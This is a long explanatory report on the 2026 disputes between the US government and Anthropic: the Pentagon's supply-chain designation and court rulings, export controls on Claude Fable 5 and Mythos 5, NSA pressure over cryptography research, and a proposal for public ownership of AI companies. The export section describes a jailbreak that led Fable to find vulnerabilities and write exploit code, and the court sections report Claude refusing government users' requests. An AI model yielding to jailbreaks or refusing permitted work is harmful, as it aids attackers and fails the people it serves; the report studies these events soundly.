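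In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can lawfully buy location records, and a model could combine them with other data into profiles of millions of people. On weapons, he objected that Claude was not yet reliable enough for decisions where a mistake could kill. He repeatedly offered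 to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

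Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

Hegseth then accused Anthropic, in his own post, of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if that activity had nothing to do with defence. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

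Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The main power in the Defense Production Act allows the president to require a company to accept a contract needed for national defence and perform it before other work, if it can. If the Pentagon needed more computing capacity for Claude than Anthropic had free, a priority order could make Anthropic's commercial customers wait. The Pentagon would still have to pay, and Anthropic would keep its technology.

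Hegseth already had Claude and wanted different terms. An order for the existing model without the two restrictions would have been the easier kind of order to defend. The Act also lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary, which might cover terms of use. But the Commerce Department's rules normally let a supplier reject a priority order from a customer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that the two restrictions were regular terms because it had always applied them to the Pentagon.

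The government would have had a harder time justifying an order to retrain Claude so that it never refused a military request. Anthropic does not sell such a model, and the same rules normally let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply. The government could have cited Trump's use of the Act in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators, which the company had not made before, but General Motors was already willingly preparing to make them.

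Retraining Claude also raises a free speech question. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that refusing to let a customer use a product in certain ways is not in itself speech, but adds a caveat for companies that object to creating bespoke expression. That caveat might cover training a new version of Claude to give answers that Anthropic thinks it should not give.

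The government had used the Act on AI developers before, but only to get information. In 2023 President Biden relied on it to make them report on the training of their most powerful models, a requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025. Hegseth never carried out his threat against Anthropic, so no court has decided how far the Act reaches.

### Two laws on supply-chain risk

The designation rested on two sections of the U.S. Code. Congress passed the older one, section 3252, because it feared that global supply chains had left military systems open to attack. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

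Section 3252 allows the secretary to keep a supplier out of sensitive systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. It does not let him exclude the supplier from other government agencies, or forbid defence contractors from doing unrelated business with it. Before acting, he must determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and he must tell Congress which ones he considered.

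The other law, section 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Congress passed about a year after the government banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software from its networks. Its definition of supply chain risk is broader because the risk can come from "any person" and the list of harmful acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". Under this law, an agency head can refuse to contract with a supplier and can stop contractors from using that supplier in their work for the agency, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The agency must first give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action.

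Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. In a later statement to the court, he said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon telephone the company in real time to ask for an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation.

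Anthropic produced detailed evidence that it could not do what Michael feared. Once the Pentagon installs a model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see users' questions. To alter Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using. The government offered no contrary evidence and shifted to the concern that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

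The remaining question was whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use an Anthropic executive had asked about. The proposal to telephone for exceptions is better evidence for the government, since a commander can't wait for a company to answer during an attack. But it is a reason to reject the contract or change supplier, and only weak evidence about whether Anthropic would sabotage a model.

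### Two lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under section 4713 must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It challenged the other measures in the federal district court in San Francisco, before Rita Lin, the judge who had dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI.

On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the section 3252 designation. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the decision "a disgrace". The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

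The D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. In the order, reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges traced the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal. The United States had been at war with Iran since 28 February, and the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a conflict. MeriTalk reported that they weighed this concern against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

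### The August ruling for Anthropic

Lin heard final arguments on 30 July. By then, both sides agreed that she could decide the case on the written record, according to Parloff, who covered the hearing for the legal publication Lawfare. On 27 August she granted Anthropic summary judgment on all but one of its claims. Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial, for cases in which the important facts are not in dispute.

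Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures. The government then had to show that it would have taken them even if Anthropic had refused its terms privately.

Michael's memo helped Anthropic greatly, because he wrote in it that the company's risk level had risen partly due to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had not treated the two restrictions as a danger in the two years they had been in place. Lin also stressed that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement, but this is weaker evidence, because Hegseth had chosen that day as his deadline before the statement.

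The government's other actions also made its fears hard to believe. Lin pointed out that invoking the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, whereas the designation meant treating it as a threat. These positions are less contradictory than they sound, since a military that depends on a supplier has more to fear from losing it. But that does not explain why Michael was close to signing a new contract with a company he had just called an unacceptable threat. In April, the White House was discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to deploy.

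Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth had also failed to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government admitted that Hegseth had no legal power to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

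Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before acting. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. MeriTalk reported that her ruling permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

### The September ruling for the government

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, had expressed doubts about Anthropic's case at the hearing in May. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said of Claude, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

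Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. He wrote that a question about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform when needed. Lin had described some of the same events differently, writing that the best-known refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

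The judges also disagreed about what counts as manipulation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilful control, with or without a bad motive. What mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and warned that the majority's reading could cover any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

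Her warning is serious because commercial software usually comes with limits on its use. Under the majority's reading, such a limit can justify exclusion only if an agency head also finds that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure would work. But these findings offer little protection if judges defer heavily to the agency head.

The two courts' statutory rulings are compatible, because section 3252 refers to an adversary and section 4713 does not. Their constitutional rulings are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing an essential contract term. The D.C. Circuit also held that prompt notice after the exclusion, with a fair opportunity to contest it, was enough. Lin reviewed broader measures, including a ban that covered agencies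 with no military role, so evidence of punishment was easier to find in her case.

| Measure | What the government did | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| Order to every agency to stop using Claude | Trump issued it on 27 February | Lin ruled it unlawful retaliation |
| Ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic | Hegseth announced it on 27 February | Lin ruled it unlawful, and the government conceded it had no statutory basis |
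| Section 3252 designation | Hegseth signed it on 3 March | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Section 4713 exclusion | Hegseth signed it on 3 March | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |
| Defense Production Act | Hegseth only threatened to use it | No ruling |

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of civil rights cases. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a narrower purpose. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample,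 but they show the September ruling may not last.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government argues that a supplier should not be able to forbid a use of AI in war that Congress allows, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he says it can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI).

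This is a good argument against buying from Anthropic. The Pentagon has to plan operations around its tools, and a restriction that looks clear in a contract may be hard to apply in a war. If Claude helps identify a target and an officer approves it in three seconds, the two sides could easily disagree about whether a human made the decision.

The need for military control is a much weaker argument for the rest of what the government did. Anthropic's refusal did not prevent the Pentagon from lawfully conducting surveillance or building autonomous weapons with another company's model, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. It also can't explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude, or why a company that supplies the army with boots should have to stop using Claude for its accounts.

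The Pentagon's best reason for going beyond its own contracts was that Claude could still reach it inside a contractor's product. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could handle this, but the rule she gave as an example exempts off-the-shelf goods, which might include some versions of Claude. The Pentagon may therefore have needed something more. A clause forbidding Claude in particular defence contracts would have been enough, and the Pentagon could have added one without calling Anthropic an adversary.

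Anthropic argues that a supplier may set limits on how its product is used and that the government may not punish it for defending those limits in public. Its right to refuse a use is less secure than its right to speak. If Dorf on Law is correct that refusing a use is not speech, a company that quietly declined the same terms would have had to rely on procurement law and due process. Arguing in public strengthened Anthropic's constitutional case but also seems to have made the government angrier.

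### Rivals and sales

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the government said it would cut ties with Anthropic. Sam Altman said the Pentagon had agreed to OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. Amodei told his staff in a memo that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater" and that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon said about them was lies. The memo leaked, and the government later cited it in court as a reason to distrust Anthropic, although Hegseth had made his decision before it became public.

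Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court as individuals, though their companies had more to gain from its exclusion. Google's Gemini had been the first model on GenAI.mil when it opened in December 2025, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers. Anthropic also lost civilian business when one of its partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

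More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. In its lawsuit, the company forecast that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen in the following months and that its federal contracts were still in place.

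Lin gave the growth little weight because her order had suspended most of the measures by then. But the section 4713 exclusion remained in force throughout, so that measure alone evidently did not cripple the company. Most of Anthropic's customers have no connection to the Pentagon, and the greatest danger to its sales was Hegseth's attempt to make other companies choose between the two.

Some of that pressure may continue without the ban. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The exclusion covers only work for the Pentagon, but a contractor whose engineers use Claude on every project would have to prove that none of Claude's output reached a defence contract, so using another company's model for everything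 may be cheaper.

The Pentagon's measures restricted who could use Claude in government work but did not stop Anthropic from selling its newest models to other customers. In June, the Commerce Department stopped those sales with export controls.

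## The export-control order against Anthropic's strongest models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. They returned on 1 July. Commerce controlled whom Anthropic could serve with the models for 18 days, though it never took possession of them.

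### A voluntary framework

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave several agencies 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" for examining models with advanced hacking abilities before their release. In April, Anthropic had alarmed officials with an early version of Mythos, which it said had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

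The director of the NSA would use classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners. The order calls for safeguards to protect confidentiality and intellectual property and to guard against insider risk.

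Under Section 3(c), none of this authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created one without a supporting statute. But that limit applies only to Section 3, and another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. The order therefore did not protect developers from a licence requirement under a different law, and Commerce soon found a law it could use.

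### Amazon's report

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report and acted on it. Some press reports said Amazon had gone to Anthropic first. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic but also sells competing models, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export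 controls on latest AI models*, an Amazon spokesperson said that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks, but declined to discuss the details.

Officials say they used export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable. "Export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours," one told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

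Anthropic described a much less serious problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known. It later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported that all eight could write the same demonstration of an attack.

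If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable took little away from attackers. Nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the government in a letter to lift the restrictions, calling the ability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. But Anthropic tested only the examples in the report, so its results don't show what a determined attacker might have gained from the same technique. Anthropic denies a Fox Business report that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. The government has not published the evidence that would settle this.

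### How an export rule stopped a domestic service

Export controls usually apply to things that leave the country. American rules also cover a "deemed export", in which someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If a French engineer in San Francisco reads controlled source code, that counts as an export to France. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the rule covers many students and engineers on work visas.

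Commerce imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular product. These letters take effect at once, without public consultation. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Commerce had previously sent them to Nvidia about products bound for China.

The letter to Anthropic treated remote use of Fable or Mythos as a release of the model. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to let either model answer a question from someone in Paris, or from a French citizen in Ohio. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because an American address does not reveal a user's citizenship. Guessing users' citizenship would have been dangerous, since wilful violations of export law carry up to 20 years in prison. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom, Rozenshtein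 warned, might have been needed to fix the flaw.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground fits poorly with an order that also covered British and Canadian citizens. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

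Rozenshtein considers the model weights the best candidate for the exported technology. Claude's users never receive the weights, so a rule about weights would have restricted some of Anthropic's foreign employees but not its public service.

A model's dangerous answer might also qualify as technology under the regulations, which define the term to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. That could cover instructions for breaking into a computer. This definition would support controls on particular answers, but Commerce imposed its requirement on the models themselves and did not say which controlled items their answers would help anyone build.

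Commerce could justify blocking every foreign user only by treating access itself as an export. It had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Mayer Brown says the technology industry has relied widely on that advice. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have had little purpose if Commerce already had that power.

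Commerce could reply that access to a model gives away more than access to ordinary software, because a foreign company can distil the model's answers into a model of its own. The alleged Chinese campaigns make this a reasonable concern. But Harvard Law Review points out that the rule on deemed exports excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably does not make every answer from Claude a controlled release.

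Commerce therefore had a strong legal case for controlling the weights but a weak one for controlling ordinary use of the models. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the company with little to seek in court.

Commerce could have controlled models through a public rule. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued one that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models and gave 18 close allies preferential treatment. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, saying it burdened innovation. Its June 2026 letter to one company, Anthropic, went further than the rule and initially made no exception for allies.

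### What Anthropic agreed to

In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable. Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, but only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

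Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, citing Commerce's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system meant to detect forbidden requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

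Anthropic also made broader promises. It will give the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials can test both before a general release. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share its misuse reports before publishing them, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It will also work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

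Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to score jailbreaks. The proposed score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low for added ability, because weaker models could do the same. It might score high for ease of use, since press accounts said the researchers had only rephrased a question. With a shared scale, the two sides would at least have known which of these points they disagreed about.

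It is unclear whether Anthropic had to make these promises to get the controls lifted, or accepted other terms in private. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which could mean anything from adding the new classifier to giving the government a say in how the model behaves. Commerce has also not explained why it considered a flaw serious enough to stop Fable worldwide but did not restrict other models with similar abilities.

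### GPT-5.6 and the question of licensing

OpenAI faced similar pressure in the same month. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had not planned to restrict the model and did so at the White House's request, according to Politico, as cited in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. Sam Altman called it "bad news". OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

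Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions*, and made the full argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government had stopped one model and then asked a competitor to hold back another, and the competitor could see what might happen if it refused. The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion on 26 June.

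A licence is permission that someone must get before acting, with a penalty for going ahead without it. Commerce imposed one on Anthropic, though only for foreign users and only after the models were on sale. OpenAI had no such legal duty, but it complied with a government request and waited 12 days for approval. The government's denial is correct about the text of the June order, which does not require a licence. But Conner is right about how the GPT-5.6 launch worked, because OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its best product overnight and couldn't treat a request from the same government as optional.

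It is harder to say whether these two cases amount to a lasting system. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but refused to publish it. Conner writes that outsiders do not know which models it covers, who may see it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Outsiders also cannot check whether officials have made it a predictable and truly voluntary process.

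The arrangement is in some respects worse for developers than an ordinary licence. A drug company that applies for approval knows roughly what evidence the regulator wants and can challenge a refusal in court. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that Trump's officials had created an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as quoted by PYMNTS. OpenAI had no formal refusal to challenge because officially it had agreed to wait.

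### The NSA and secret discoveries

By December the government was also trying to influence what AI companies did with their discoveries. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the alarm came from unpublished breakthroughs, not from the papers Anthropic had just released. The companies had not broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption.

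*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the NSA's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, that they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause in the statement. They had told the government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

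There is a good case for keeping such a discovery secret for a while. Banks, phone makers and governments need years to replace a form of encryption, but an attacker could use a published method at once. Attackers could also read encrypted messages they had already recorded, which no software update would protect. Neither company claims it can keep out a skilled foreign intelligence service, and limiting the research to a few people would leave fewer ways for it to leak.

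Secrecy has worked before. In the 1970s, IBM researchers discovered a powerful method of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and designed a widely used cipher to resist it. They kept the method secret after discussions with the NSA, and academic researchers did not publish it until about 1990. IBM's Don Coppersmith revealed this history in 1994. But AI may make it impossible to keep a discovery secret for that long, because a competitor with a similar model can try the same problem.

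The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser makes this argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume a discovery will stay in one country or a few companies. A pause could also delay reassuring results. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that three of the four papers Anthropic published on 30 November supported the security of some newer encryption methods.

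The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. It kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years so that it could exploit it. In 2017, hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and the WannaCry attack then used the tool to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. If the NSA controls who learns of a weakness in encryption, it may be tempted to keep it secret for too long.

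A short delay with a deadline would be easier to justify than a general pause. The companies could tell the people who maintain the affected systems about the flaw, give them time to prepare, and then publish. A civilian agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets American encryption standards, should help choose the date, because it has no reason to want the flaw left unfixed.

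### Can other countries rely on American models?

Companies in allied countries lost access to Fable without warning, including those that used it through Amazon's or another company's cloud. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, University of Surrey, August 2026) concludes that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence and that another government can now revoke it. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

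Few countries can respond by training a frontier model of their own. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, not including electricity or researchers. A single frontier training cluster draws at least 25 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts. Many national projects also depend on American suppliers, so a government that builds its own data centre may still need permission to buy the chips.

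Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a cheaper kind of independence, in which a government stores the weights of an open model and runs it on computers it controls. This would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to test regularly whether they can switch to the open model. A government would also need enough hardware to run the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models.

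The open model would also be weaker at the tasks that matter most for security. British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 a set of 41 recent flaws in a browser component, and it never managed the most serious kind of attack. The best closed models, tested without their usual safeguards, managed it on about 20 of the flaws. American officials have reportedly considered restricting Chinese open models too, which could leave both an ally's main supplier and its backup subject to decisions in Washington.

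It is too early to tell how much the June order has changed what foreign customers buy. Many of the national programmes that Woodward and Rogoyski describe began before it, and politicians' warnings do not always lead to new data centres. Woodward and Rogoyski offer satellite navigation as a useful precedent. Europe built its own system, Galileo, because the United States could deny access to GPS in a crisis, even though it was an ally and provided the service for free. Governments that reason the same way about AI will spend a lot of money on weaker models, and some of their companies will choose Chinese ones.

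### Emergency power without favouritism

Governments need a way to stop a dangerous model quickly. In 2025, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations. If a newly released model let anyone attack hospitals or power stations, it would be unreasonable to wait for Congress to act, and publishing the evidence might teach attackers the method. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a fair and transparent process.

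An export rule is an odd way to prevent misuse of a jailbreak, because American criminals can use it as easily as foreign ones. If Anthropic had been able to check users' citizenship, the order would have left American criminals with access to Fable. Because Anthropic could not, the order also cut off people who were using the model to find and fix flaws in their own software.

The risk of favouritism is serious because officials can damage one company while its competitors keep selling. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale while Fable was unavailable, and Amazon, which prompted the order, sells competing models. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude, and Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that he had been right to exclude the company. EFF, a civil liberties group, argues that the government has repeatedly singled Anthropic out.

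None of this proves that officials wanted to help a competitor. They held back OpenAI's next model two weeks later and lifted the controls on Anthropic fairly quickly, which suggests that they were worried about hacking. But keeping their reasons secret for security would also hide any political motive. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Without a published standard to apply, even honest officials may favour companies with good connections in Washington.

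In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government lacks a standard way to evaluate these risks and proportionate remedies for them. The government could have begun by requiring Anthropic to block the particular technique within a few days, or to refuse all security-related requests until it had a fix. Either would have left most of Fable's users unaffected.

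Congress should give the government a narrow emergency power to restrict a model for a week or two. Officials would have to give the developer their evidence in writing, let independent specialists test it, and get a judge's approval to extend the restriction. They should also have to run the same test on competing models. If they had done so in June, they would have learned within days whether GPT-5.5 could do what they feared Fable could do, and would have had to restrict both models or explain the difference.

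## Proposals for the state to own AI companies

In June 2026, the same month the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, politicians from both parties proposed that the public should own part of the AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sides with the Democrats, wanted the public to own half of their shares. President Trump suggested that the companies give the public a stake. In November, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for the state to take full ownership of the companies. None of these proposals has become law.

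### Sanders's plan for half the shares

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June, would require a company to pay a one-time tax by issuing new shares to a public fund until the fund held half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. The existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would be worth about half as much.

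The fund would receive half of every class of shares, including any that carry extra votes. Seven commissioners would cast the fund's votes and elect as many directors as those votes allow. The president would pick the commissioners from lists from congressional leaders, with Senate approval, and no more than four could belong to one party. The fund's directors could put worker welfare, public safety and other listed goals ahead of profit.

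With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority, but couldn't pass one if all the other shareholders objected. In a company with many small investors, who rarely vote together, the commission would usually win. The company would still own its models, so the government would influence them only through the board.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. The source of the cash is less clear. Large American companies typically pay dividends of 1% to 2% of their share price, and some AI companies pay none. The fund could sell shares to make up the difference, but it would then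 own less than half of each company.

Sanders's office also says that if AI companies lost value, the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but payments to the public would shrink if the fund lost value.

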